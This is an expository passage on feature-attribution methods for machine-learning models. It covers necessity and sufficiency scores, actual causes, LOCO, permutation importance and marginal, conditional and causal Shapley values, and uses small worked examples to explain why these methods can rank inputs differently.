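A diversity term makes the features' counts more similar, because once the generator has changed x1 in one copy, the term rewards changing a different feature in the next. On credit data, Mothilal and colleagues found that the counts agreed less with LIME and SHAP when the generator included this term.

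### Combining the two scores

Necessity and sufficiency can rank different inputs first, so one might want a score that requires both. Pearl defined the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, as the probability that the output would occur with the input present and not occur with it absent. In the spam example, PNS is 0.19 for the blocked address and 0.81 for the link. These values equal the average effects because adding a property never turns spam into acceptable mail. The combined score therefore ranks the link first and no longer shows the one respect in which the blocked address scored higher.

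Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, adapt PNS to neural networks in a method called FANS. The cause they study is the act of perturbing a set of inputs, and the effect is a change in the output. FANS scores a set as follows:

1. It takes real cases that resemble the one to be explained and gives more weight to those in which perturbing the set changes the output.
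2. In these cases it perturbs the other inputs instead, and counts how often the output stays the same. This is the necessity of the perturbation.
3. It then gives more weight to cases in which perturbing the other inputs leaves the output unchanged.
4. In these it perturbs the set, and counts how often the output changes. This is the sufficiency of the perturbation.
5. It adds the two results, each multiplied by the probability of the cases it came from.

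The names are almost the reverse of those Mothilal and colleagues use. If perturbing an input is sufficient to change the output, the input's original value was necessary for the original output.

FANS perturbs a set of inputs by giving each one a 50% chance of being replaced with a baseline value, which depends on the type of data. It also needs a radius for the neighbourhood and a threshold above which a difference in output counts as a change. By definition, both take the values that maximise PNS. In practice, Chen, Cai and colleagues use a standard statistical rule for the radius and set the threshold at the largest change that very faint noise produces.

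Perturbing nearby cases can reveal an input's influence when perturbing the original case does not. In the FANS paper's example, the output is 1 if X1 − X2 exceeds 1, so X3 has no effect. All three inputs equal 1, and all baselines are 0. Replacing inputs with their baselines never changes the output, so ordinary perturbation tests can give both X1 and X3 a score of zero. FANS can separate them because it also tests nearby cases, where perturbing X1 may change the output but perturbing X3 never does.

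They compared FANS with other methods on three sets of images and three sets of graphs. On the images, it reduced infidelity, the mismatch between the scores and the network's response to perturbed inputs, by 47, 29 and 26 per cent relative to the next best method. A test that removes the top-ranked inputs step by step showed smaller gains, of 0.2 to 3.8 per cent. On the one data set with known correct answers, FANS recovered 58 per cent of the important features, fewer than the 62 per cent recovered by a rival method. Comparison with known answers is the more independent check, because the infidelity and removal tests score methods on the same response to perturbation that FANS is built to find.

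Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use counterfactuals that fail as well as those that succeed. For each case they generate 50 altered copies that change the output and 50 that don't. For each input they then estimate two distributions, p for its values in the successful copies and q for its values in the failed ones. The score is

d = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The value of d is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In one of the paper's examples, p is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and q has 95 per cent of its mass spread evenly over the same range and the rest between 2 and 5. The integrals are 0.95 and 1.05, so d is about 0.095.

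Counterfactual Importance Distribution (CID) is closer to feature selection than its name suggests. The two distributions are identical exactly when the input is independent of the output among the generated copies, so d measures marginal relevance in an artificial sample. CID would miss both coins in the earlier example if the generator turned them over at random.

Conti and colleagues tested CID on a logistic regression for diabetes and a random forest for heart disease, neither of which is a neural network. For diabetes, CID's top four inputs overlapped by 46 to 57 per cent with those of DiCE, SHAP and LIME, while those three overlapped by 67 to 84 per cent with one another. They also replaced inputs with their averages, starting from the top of each ranking, and measured the fall in the predicted probability. CID scored 0.54 for diabetes, with a margin of error of 0.26, and the next best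 method scored 0.13. For heart disease, CID tied with LIME at about 1.8, but the paper's formula averages differences between probabilities, so it cannot give a score above 1. The heart disease scores may still show which methods did better, but their size has no clear meaning.

The scores also depend on the generator. When Conti and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times for one patient, CID varied more than DiCE, which they attribute to randomness in the generated copies.

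### When no single change is enough

An email from a blocked address is spam for two reasons if it also contains a link and comes from a stranger. If we unblock the address, the link and the unknown sender still make it spam, and if we remove the link, the blocked address still does. No single property is a but-for cause, so a test that changes one input at a time gives all three a score of zero. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. About 10 per cent of the spam in the example is overdetermined, including 81 per cent of the spam from blocked addresses, which is why the necessity of A is so low.

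The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which he developed with Pearl, allows for back-up reasons. A set of inputs with certain values is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

1. The inputs had these values and the output occurred.
2. Under some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables, changing the set would have changed the output.
3. No smaller set meets the first two conditions.

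In the version that Mothilal and colleagues use, the contingency may give the other inputs any values, as long as the output still occurs when the set keeps its own values. We can therefore imagine the email without its link. The blocked address then decides the outcome, so it is an actual cause. The link is also an actual cause, because we can imagine the email with an unblocked address.

This fixes the zero scores but no longer ranks the inputs. For any spam email with a link, we can imagine an unblocked address and an unknown sender, in which case the link decides the outcome. The necessity of B therefore becomes 1, but so does the necessity of A and of C. The link even counts as a cause when the sender is a blocked acquaintance and the link played no part in the result. Mothilal and colleagues return to but-for causes for their own scores.

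Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter because a contingency may hold other variables only at their actual values. For the email with all three properties, no single property is a cause under this revision, but the address and the link together are a cause, and so are the address and the unknown sender. Changing both properties in either pair makes the email acceptable.

Holding a variable at its actual value matters only if the variable would otherwise have changed, as Alice's record of never failing a credit check would have in the bank example. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a similar example with a network. An applicant has a predicted default risk of 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or more as high. Changing "high expenses" lowers the risk to 0.41. Changing "negative cashflow" does not lower it below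 0.5, because in the paper's causal model of this applicant the change causes another risk factor, unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure is held absent, as it actually was, the risk falls below 0.5. Both high expenses and negative cashflow are therefore actual causes.

Finding every such cause requires a large search. Each variable can be changed, held at its actual value or left to follow its own equation, so 28 variables allow up to 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Strobel and colleagues test whole groups of combinations at once. Their algorithm calculates the lowest and highest outputs that a group could produce. It discards the group if no combination changes the outcome, accepts it as proof of a cause if every combination does, and otherwise splits it in two. It tries small sets of inputs first, so it can skip any larger set that contains a cause already found.

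On artificial problems with yes-or-no variables, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables within the 180-second limit, and the median time with 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. An exhaustive search, which tries every combination, failed with 22 or more variables. On a network that flags households in a US food-assistance programme for review, the algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per household, compared with 43 for the exhaustive search. Treating the inputs as independent more than doubled the median number of causes reported for this network.

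This search returns a list of sets that are not ranked by importance. Of the 115 artificial runs that finished, 68.7 per cent had more than one minimal cause, 13.0 per cent had exactly one and 18.3 per cent had none. In the runs with none, no combination of input values moved the output by more than 0.3, the threshold for counting as a change.

### Scores for sets of inputs

Another reply to the objection is to score sets by their sufficiency. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, define the explanation score of a set S as

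E(S) = 1 − log P(Y = y | do(S)) / log P(Y = y)

where do(S) fixes the inputs in S at their actual values. The score is 1 if they guarantee the output, 0 if fixing them leaves its probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the output less likely. Their own example is a system that fails only when both of its components fail. When both are healthy, each alone guarantees that the system works, so each scores 1 and the pair also scores 1. Scores that add up across inputs could not express this.

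For the email with all three properties, the blocked address scores 1, the link scores 0.50, and the link and the unknown sender together score 1. The method tries sets in order of size and stops at the first size where a set's score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would report the blocked address but omit the link and the unknown sender, which together are also a complete explanation.

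Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, present LENS, a method that can report explanations of different sizes. It reports every set of inputs whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, unless the set contains a smaller one that also does. At a threshold of 0.95, it would report both the blocked address and the pair. At 0.9, the link would qualify alone because its sufficiency is 0.91. Sufficiency also depends on which emails are used for comparison. If the analyst copies the link only into emails that the filter had accepted, the filter marks just 47 per cent of them as spam.

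LENS also reports a necessity score, but Watson and colleagues define it as the share of cases with the output that also have the property. By that definition the link's necessity is 0.99 instead of 0.89, because nearly all spam contains a link, including spam that would still be spam without it. They mainly use the score to check how many routes to an output a list of sets covers. The blocked address and the pair together cover all of them.

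One experiment applied LENS to a network that classifies film reviews and had wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" together was sufficient to preserve the positive rating. Each of the three was also necessary, because replacing any one of them with the word "plate" reversed the rating.

Anchors searches for a single rule that nearly guarantees a prediction. On German credit data, its rule fell short of a 0.9 threshold for 14 of 100 applicants, while LENS met the threshold for all of them. LENS also found sets with higher sufficiency than SHAP's top-ranked inputs at every size from one to nine. LENS searches for exactly those sets, so the result mainly shows that SHAP's top inputs need not form the most sufficient group. LENS examines every subset, which is feasible for ten inputs, with 1,023 non-empty subsets, but not for the pixels of an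 image.

One way to rank single inputs, rather than sets of them, is to divide the credit with Shapley values. Watson and colleagues prove that v(S) in the Shapley formula can be read as the sufficiency of the set S, so an input's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the inputs added before it. For the email with all three properties, the interventional version gives 0.087 to the blocked address and 0.042 each to the link and the unknown sender. The address ranks first for this email, although its necessity over all spam is the lowest of the three.

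## Why the two rankings can put different inputs first

A feature-selection score and a counterfactual measure can put different inputs first for at least five reasons. Two inputs may carry the same information, one input may act through others, inputs may act jointly, inputs may vary by different amounts, or the network's output may differ from the label used for feature selection. Each reason can be illustrated with an example small enough to calculate exactly.

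### Two inputs with the same information

Suppose a network receives the outdoor temperature in Celsius (A), the same temperature in Fahrenheit (A′) and the humidity (B). After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, A and A′ are always equal, and B is independent of both. The network computes

f = 0.5·A + 0.5·A′ + 0.3·B

and the target equals f, which has a variance of 1.09.

A selector that scores inputs one at a time puts a temperature first, because either temperature alone explains 1 of the 1.09 units of variance, while humidity explains 0.09. LOCO puts humidity first. If the analyst removes one temperature, the refitted model uses the other and predicts just as well, so both temperatures score zero. Changing one input while holding the others fixed puts a temperature first again, because a one-unit change moves f by 0.5 for either temperature and by 0.3 for humidity.

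If humidity has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.3, LOCO agrees with the network's response and the one-at-a-time selector doesn't:

| Weight of B | First when scored alone | First under LOCO | Largest effect when edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A or A′ | B | A or A′ |
| 0.8 | A or A′ | B | B |

As an earlier example showed, selection scores don't depend on how a network divides the weight between two equal inputs. But if the weights on the two temperatures were 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, changing the Celsius entry by one unit would move the output by 0.5, 1 or 3 respectively.

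### An input that acts through others

Suppose weekly exercise (X, with variance 1) improves both fitness (M1) and sleep (M2), and a wellbeing score is their sum:

M1 = X + noise, M2 = X + noise, Y = M1 + M2

where each noise term is independent and has a variance of 0.25. Anyone who knows a person's fitness and sleep can calculate Y, so exercise adds nothing. Its LOCO score is zero, against 0.25 each for fitness and sleep. A network that fits these data perfectly computes M1 + M2, and its output doesn't move when someone edits the exercise entry.

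In the world, exercise ranks first. Raising it by one standard deviation raises fitness and sleep by 1 each and wellbeing by 2. Raising fitness alone by one standard deviation (1.12) raises wellbeing by only 1.12.

A counterfactual measure that edits the network's inputs one at a time agrees with LOCO here, and both put exercise last. The two disagree only when the counterfactual measure uses a causal model in which exercise affects fitness and sleep.

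### Inputs that act jointly

Another kind of disagreement arises in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's example, where Y = Z·W plus noise and Q is a proxy for Z. Suppose all three inputs are standard normal, Z and Q have a correlation of 0.8, and W is independent of both. No input predicts anything alone. Z and Q together also predict nothing without W, so W's conditional importance (its LOCO score for the best possible model) is 1, the whole variance of Z·W. Without Z, the best prediction is 0.8·Q·W, which still explains 0.64 of that variance, so Z scores 0.36, while Q scores zero.

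In a network that computes Z·W, raising Z by one unit changes the output by W, and raising W by one unit changes it by Z. These changes have the same distribution, so a measure based on changing inputs ranks Z and W equally, while LOCO scores W much higher. Shapley shares are also highest for W, at 0.61, compared with 0.29 for Z and 0.11 for Q.

Z scores lower only because the data set contains a substitute for it, Q, which the network never uses. If the analyst deleted Q, Z would score 1 and the tie would return.

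### Inputs that vary by different amounts

Rankings can also differ when the inputs are independent and the function is a weighted sum of them. Let f = 10·a + b, where a has a standard deviation of 0.05 and b has one of 1. A one-unit change in a moves the output by 10, and a one-unit change in b moves it by 1. But a varies so little that it contributes only (10 × 0.05)² = 0.25 to the variance of f, while b contributes 1. All the selection scores based on explained variance therefore put b first, because it explains 80 per cent of the variance.

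Two counterfactual measures rank the inputs differently in this case. A one-unit change has a larger effect for a, but permutation importance is higher for b, because shuffling replaces each value with another that occurs in the data. For a best possible model that is a sum of separate terms, an input's permutation importance under squared error is twice the variance of its term (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025, *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*). Permutation importance is therefore 0.5 for a and 2 for b.

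If a is a drug dose that doctors keep within a narrow range, it may explain little about which patients recover, yet changing the dose beyond that range could affect recovery more than changing any other input. Measuring each input in standard deviations would put b first on every score here, but it would assume that nobody will change the dose by more than it usually varies.

A selection score can be built to follow the per-unit effect. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) discusses a version of LOCO proposed by Verdinelli and Wasserman. This version divides the LOCO score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For a linear function the result is the squared weight, so a scores 100 and b scores 1. In the three-input example, f = X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3, it raises X1 and X2 from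 0.19 to 1 and leaves X3 at 2.25. The score is undefined for exact copies, because their LOCO score and their unpredictable variance are both zero.

### A label that the network does not reproduce

Suppose the label is Y = 2·A + B, where A and B are independent and have variance 1. During training, the sensor for A was broken and recorded only zeros, so the network never learned to use A and computes f = B. An analyst later applies feature selection to complete records with the true labels. It ranks A first because A explains four-fifths of the label's variance. A counterfactual measure ranks B first because changing A does not change the network's output. The two rankings would agree if the analyst replaced the labels with the network's outputs.

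A well-trained network can also leave out an input that predicts the label. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the best possible model doesn't need an input that predicts the label only through its correlation with another input.

### When different kinds of irrelevance coincide

Raskutti and colleagues prove four lemmas about when an input that is irrelevant in one sense must be irrelevant in another.

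- **The function and conditional relevance.** Suppose the target equals f exactly, f is smooth enough, and each input still varies over a continuous range once the others are known. Then f ignores an input exactly when its conditional relevance is zero. If the input adds no information, f must be constant over all the values the input can still take. When only one such value remains, as with the two temperatures, f is trivially constant over it, and this reveals nothing about how f responds to an edit.
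- **LOCO and conditional relevance.** Both are zero for the same inputs if the family of models can represent the true distribution of the target, with or without the input in question, and only that distribution minimises the measure of error.
- **Marginal relevance and effect in the world.** Both are zero for the same inputs if an experimenter assigns the input at random, every value under study can occur, and the outcome under an assigned value is the one that person would have had under it anyway. Random assignment makes the people who received a value comparable with everyone else.
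- **Conditional and marginal relevance.** If an input is independent of the others and has no conditional relevance, it has no marginal relevance. The reverse fails, as in the earlier example of two fair coins whose target is 1 when they differ.

Four of the five examples break an assumption that would have linked the two rankings:

| Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Two temperatures | Each input still varies once the others are known |
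| Exercise, fitness and sleep | The input is independent of the others |
| Z·W with a proxy | There is no interaction, which the reverse of the last lemma would need |
| f = 10·a + b | None |
| Broken sensor | The target equals the network's output |

In the exercise example, we would need two lemmas to infer from exercise's zero conditional relevance that it has no effect in the world. By the first, zero conditional relevance implies zero marginal relevance if exercise is independent of fitness and sleep. By the second, zero marginal relevance implies no effect if exercise is randomly assigned. Exercise influences both fitness and sleep, so the first lemma does not apply.

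The two rankings differ for the function 10·a + b even though it satisfies the assumptions that link the function to conditional relevance. The lemmas only establish when scores are zero, and both of this function's inputs are relevant in every sense. Two methods that satisfy a lemma will agree about which inputs to discard, but they may disagree about which input comes first unless only one is relevant.

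### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues also compared methods on artificial data. They wrote ten rules for generating a target. Each rule had 18 inputs, six with a designed role and twelve that were noise. For each rule, they drew seven data sets of 50 cases, seven of 500 and seven of 5,000. When a method needed a trained model, they mostly supplied the true function instead, so that fitting errors could not affect the scores.

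Exceptions included LOCO, SAGE (which estimates Shapley shares of predictive value), and a score based on decision trees, all of which used fitted models.

They calculated the share of total importance that each method assigned to inputs that are irrelevant in a given sense. This share shows which kinds of input a method rates as important, but not which single input it ranked first.

One rule used redundant inputs in three pairs of near-copies, and the target depended on the average of each pair. Permutation importance and integrated gradients gave high scores to both members of a pair. Integrated gradients adds up the function's sensitivity to an input along a path from a baseline to the actual case. The Lasso gave the second member a weight of zero, and knockoffs gave some of the second members a smaller score. LOCO gave both members low scores, as an earlier section described. Raskutti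 and colleagues class the second member as having no causal effect, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that they generate the target from both members.

In a related rule, the target depended on only one member of each pair, and the other was a noisy proxy for it. Correlation assigned importance to the proxies, while knockoffs assigned them none and separated them from the real inputs more clearly as the sample grew. Editing the proxies cannot change the true function's output because the function does not contain them.

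*Mediated inputs.* Another rule had two chains of three inputs. Each input influenced the next, and only the last influenced the target directly. Correlation gave high scores to inputs throughout the chains. SAGE also gave the early inputs positive scores, because they help predict the target in sets that lack the later ones. MinShap gave the early inputs a score of zero, because it uses an input's smallest contribution to any set instead of its average contribution.

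Since the true function contains only the last input of each chain, permutation importance and integrated gradients cannot assign importance to the early inputs either, even though changing an early input in the world would change the target. Simple correlation, which involves no intervention, therefore assigns importance to causes that these two measures miss.

*Confounded inputs.* In another rule, six hidden variables determined the target, and the analyst saw only a noisy reading of each. The best function for predicting the target used all six readings. But none of the 18 inputs affected the target itself, so changing whichever input a method ranked first would not have changed the target.

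Some of the differences in this simulation do come from fitting. LOCO should, in principle, detect inputs that matter only in combination, but here its fitted models failed to learn the combinations. A distinction that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen make helps to separate the causes. They divide a score's total error into model error, which arises because fitted models differ from the best possible ones, and estimation error, which arises because the analyst evaluates those models on a limited sample. For two methods it follows that

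difference in scores = difference in estimands + difference in errors

Better models and more data shrink only the second term. The difference between correlation and integrated gradients on the mediated chains comes almost entirely from the first term, because correlation needs no model and integrated gradients was applied to the true function.

The two methods can rank inputs differently without either being wrong, and averaging their rankings would produce a score with no clear meaning. Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods against one another unless they aim to measure the same kind of relevance, because a test with a single "correct" ranking would unfairly penalize methods that measure another kind.

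### Permutation importance on an optimal model

Ewald and colleagues associated permutation importance with marginal relevance because shuffling an input cuts its connection to the other inputs as well as to the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that on an optimal model the method tracks conditional relevance, which seems to narrow the gap. The score is zero exactly when the input adds nothing to the others.

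The optimal model, m, returns the average of the target for each combination of inputs. The proof assumes that the target equals m plus noise that is independent of the inputs, or that the target has only two classes. It also assumes that no input is an exact function of the others. For squared error it runs as follows:

1. If an input adds nothing once the others are known, m doesn't depend on it. Shuffling then leaves every prediction unchanged, and the score is zero.
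2. In general, the noise contributes equally to the error before and after shuffling and cancels. The score is the average of (m before shuffling − m after shuffling)².
3. If this average is zero, shuffling never changes m, so m does not depend on the input. The inputs affect the target only through m, so the input adds no information.

In the two-coin example, shuffling either coin ruins the predictions, so each has positive permutation importance even though its marginal relevance is zero. Conversely, an input that merely correlates with a useful one has positive marginal relevance but zero permutation importance.

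This settles which inputs score zero but leaves the order of the others open, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that permutation importance and LOCO can rank relevant inputs differently. Take the two temperatures again, but let them come from two slightly noisy thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, so that neither is an exact function of the other. With f = 0.5·A + 0.5·A′ + 0.3·B, the scores are:

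| Input | Permutation importance | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| A′ | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The two methods put different inputs first even though all the scores are above zero, as the theorem requires. Khan and colleagues show that if the inputs were independent, permutation importance would be exactly twice LOCO for any function that is a sum of separate terms, so the rankings would match.

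The rankings also match, even with correlated inputs, if the analyst replaces A with a value drawn from its distribution given the observed A′ and B. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under squared error, the resulting rise in the optimal model's error is twice LOCO. A method that changes inputs and a method that removes them and refits can therefore estimate the same quantity.

Khan and colleagues show that an input's permutation importance, on an optimal model, is an average of squared treatment effects. Each effect compares two values of the input for people who are alike on the other inputs. Squaring stops opposite effects from cancelling. In one of their simulations, X1 raises the outcome by 2 per unit in half of the population and lowers it by 2 per unit in the other half, while X5 lowers it by 2 per unit for everyone. The average effect of X1 is zero, but both inputs have a permutation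 importance of 8.

This causal reading requires that every value of the input be possible for every kind of person, and that no hidden factor link the input to the outcome once the other inputs are known. The confounded simulation violates the second condition. The exercise example also violates it, because the inputs held fixed, fitness and sleep, are consequences of exercise. Exercise has zero permutation importance in that example despite its large effect.

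### How close a real network comes

A trained network is not the optimal model, so the theorem applies only approximately. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the permutation score of an irrelevant input tends to zero as the training data grow, if the network's output responds less and less to shuffling that input. They tested this on a range of models, including ordinary neural networks, using eight kinds of simulated data with up to 100 inputs. In most simulations, they set correlations of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 between inputs. Irrelevant inputs generally scored close to zero. In some of the highly correlated settings, the neural networks gave them small positive scores, far below those of the relevant inputs.

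They also added an artificial input to the bicycle-rental data. It had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real inputs but carried no further information about rentals. Its permutation importance was about zero, but a score for how well it predicts rentals on its own was clearly positive.

The main danger is that nearly identical inputs can make an irrelevant input look important. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two irrelevant inputs were almost equal, and the fitted linear model contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2. On real records the two parts nearly cancel, so the term does almost no harm to the predictions and training may leave it in place. Shuffling X1 alone breaks the cancellation. If both inputs have a variance of 1, the squared error rises by about 0.26, and X1 looks important even though it carries no information about the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues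 regard this as an estimation error, since the optimal model would not contain the term. They are correct, but the result still shows how this particular model responds to an edit.

A network with low error on new data may still not be close to optimal for this purpose, because it must also respond correctly to shuffled records, some of which may combine values that never occur together. Khan and colleagues warn that permutation estimates become biased when inputs correlate strongly, because models extrapolate poorly in regions with few cases. The theorem is a reasonable guide for a network that predicts the label of interest about as well as the inputs allow, had plenty of training data, and has no inputs that nearly duplicate each other. For such a network, a permutation score near zero suggests that the input adds little to the others. A high score is weaker evidence that the input would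 come first under LOCO.

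## Whether the other inputs stay fixed when one is changed

Counterfactual measures can disagree with one another about the most important input because they can differ in whether the other inputs stay fixed when one is changed. Suppose a network's inputs include a person's income and savings. If a clerk corrects the income in her record, the savings entry stays the same, but if her employer gives her a pay rise, her savings will probably grow too.

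In the running example, f = X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3, the correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2 fits three causal arrangements. X1 may influence X2, with X2 equal to 0.9·X1 plus independent noise, X2 may influence X1 in the same way, or a hidden variable may influence both, so that changing one leaves the other alone. The table gives the change in f when each input rises by one unit:

| What happens to the other inputs | X1 | X2 | X3 |
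|---|---|---|---|
| They stay fixed | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X1 influences X2 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X2 influences X1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| A hidden variable influences X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

When X1 influences X2, raising X1 by one unit changes f by 1 directly and by 0.9 through X2. If all the variables are normally distributed, the three arrangements produce the same data. The network is also the same in every row, so neither the data nor the network can show which arrangement is the real one. The first row is enough for someone who only edits records.

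### Three ways to fill in the unknown inputs

Shapley values require the same choice, because calculating v(S), the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, takes a rule for filling in the others. If x_S stands for the known values, the options are:

- Marginal (also called interventional): v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The analyst draws the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, whatever the known values are. The main objection is that this creates inputs that never occur.
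- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The analyst draws the other inputs from cases that share the known values. The main objection is that inputs the network ignores can receive credit.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The other inputs respond as they would in the world. The main objection is that the analyst needs a causal graph, which the data often cannot supply.

The dispute grew out of the SHAP software. Its designers, Lundberg and Lee, defined their scores with conditional sampling, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so the program used marginal sampling as an approximation. The approximation is exact when the inputs are independent. Other researchers later tried to improve on it by estimating the conditional distributions more accurately. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think marginal sampling already gave the right quantity.

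They distinguish a real feature from the entry that the network receives. Normally the entry copies the feature. An intervention on the network sets some entries to chosen values regardless of their features, while the remaining entries still copy theirs. The causal relations among the real features then make no difference, and the remaining entries keep their usual joint distribution. The only causal fact the analyst needs is that the entries determine the output.

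Janzing and colleagues also tested marginal Shapley values numerically, by fitting linear models to randomly chosen features from smartphone motion data. They defined an input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean. Over 1,000 runs, marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones did. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, as Chen and colleagues derive, so the result followed from how the true contribution was defined.

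Defenders of conditional sampling want the network to receive realistic inputs. Aas and colleagues argued that marginal values can mislead when inputs are highly correlated, and Frye and colleagues objected to evaluating a model on impossible cases. But Sundararajan and Najmi found, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), that conditional sampling is highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no two applicants in a bank's records have the same income, age or debt, and the analyst conditions on the raw records. Any one value then identifies a single applicant, so all three inputs receive equal credit even if the network uses only income.

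Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data, and they do not always consider it a mistake to credit an input the model doesn't use. For example, a lender might leave ethnicity out of its model but include inputs that reveal it, and a conditional Shapley value for ethnicity could expose this. They also found a faster way to share credit among correlated inputs. In their gene experiment, marginal Shapley values recovered more of the true genes when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated inputs. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating conditional values took six hours. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as controversial.

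### Adding a causal graph

Conditional sampling preserves correlations but does not distinguish causes from effects, so it gives the same scores for all three arrangements of X1 and X2. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead use a causal graph to model interventions on the real variables. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they let the other features change in response.

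One example from Heskes and colleagues is a network that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature, but in practice uses only temperature. Marginal Shapley values give the same explanation for its predictions on two 13-degree days, one in winter and one in autumn. They object that people explain an outcome by comparing it with what is normal, and 13 degrees is warm for winter but cool for autumn.

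In an invented example, the network predicts 100 more rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 14 in autumn. For a winter day and an autumn day that are both 13 degrees, the predictions are 300 rentals above the yearly average, and marginal Shapley values credit all 300 to temperature. Causal Shapley values for the winter day are −300 for season and +600 for temperature. For the autumn day they are +200 for season and +100 for temperature, so the top input is season, which the network ignores. Season's credit is entirely indirect and comes from its effect on temperature. That is useful to someone planning for next autumn, but editing the season entry would not change the prediction.

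A correct graph still doesn't settle the ranking, because the order in which the analyst sets the inputs matters. Half of all orders set temperature before season, and in those orders season can no longer affect it. Frye and colleagues' "asymmetric" Shapley values use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If X1 influences X2 in the running example, and all three inputs equal 1, the scores are:

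| Shapley value | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Causal, all orders | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Causal, causes before effects | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Averaging over all orders ranks X3 narrowly first, even though X1 has the larger total effect. Restricting the orders puts X1 first, but Heskes and colleagues show that this has a drawback. In the earlier example, a network returns 1 when two fair coins differ. When the output is 1, each coin receives 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from one coin to the other, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although the coins and the network have not changed.

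*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients to take a causal graph into account. A second model predicts each input from its causes. An input's credit is its direct effect on the output plus its effect through the inputs it influences. If an input has causes, it gets direct credit only for the part of its value that those causes do not predict. With a baseline of zero, the method again gives 1.9, 0.1 and 1.5 for the running example.

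The method is much faster than causal Shapley values, and Michiels and colleagues report about equal accuracy on simulated data with a known causal model. They designed it for problems such as finding the proteins that switch genes on, where ordinary methods tend to rank those genes above the proteins. They acknowledge that an input absent from the network can receive credit. The ranking also depends on the graph being correct, since reversing the arrow between X1 and X2 would put X2 first.

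### Inputs that never occur

The objection to marginal sampling also applies to permutation importance. In an example from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), a model receives both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men. The model saw no such cases in training, so its outputs for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on a simulated target, a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the other weights ran from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases. When all inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them by weight. When two of the inputs with weight 1 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked this pair above the other inputs with the same weight in both kinds of model, and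 often above an input with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. Larger samples reduced the distortion, and removed it when the correlation was weak.

Shuffling x2 can make it look important to a random forest even when the target depends only on x1, if the two inputs are strongly correlated. The shuffle can pair a high x1 with a low x2, a combination that almost never occurs in the training data. Each tree then predicts an average of either training cases where both inputs are high or cases where both are low. If a tree uses the low cases, its prediction changes greatly, which raises the measured importance of x2.

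An analyst can avoid impossible inputs by refitting the model without the input, or by shuffling it only among cases with similar values of the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends conditional measures and knockoffs. These remedies change what the score measures. Refitting gives leave-one-out importance, and conditional replacement ranks inputs in the same order when the model is optimal. An analyst who uses these remedies is therefore asking which input helps prediction again.

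### Words removed from a sentence

The same problem arises when an analyst deletes words from a language model's input to find out which ones mattered. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that for a single trained network there is no ambiguity about what changed the output, because someone replaced the word and the output changed. They are rejecting a common argument against unfamiliar inputs, which is that we can't tell whether the missing word or the strangeness of the input changed the output.

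Their own objection is that people expect importance scores to reflect what a network learned from data, but removing an input can produce scores that don't. Suppose a network classifies single words as positive or negative, and the analyst removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The network's output for the symbol then depends largely on its random starting weights and other training settings. Two networks might both give "good" a positive score of 0.9, while one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. The importance of "good" would then be 0.4 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, although both had learned the same thing about the word.

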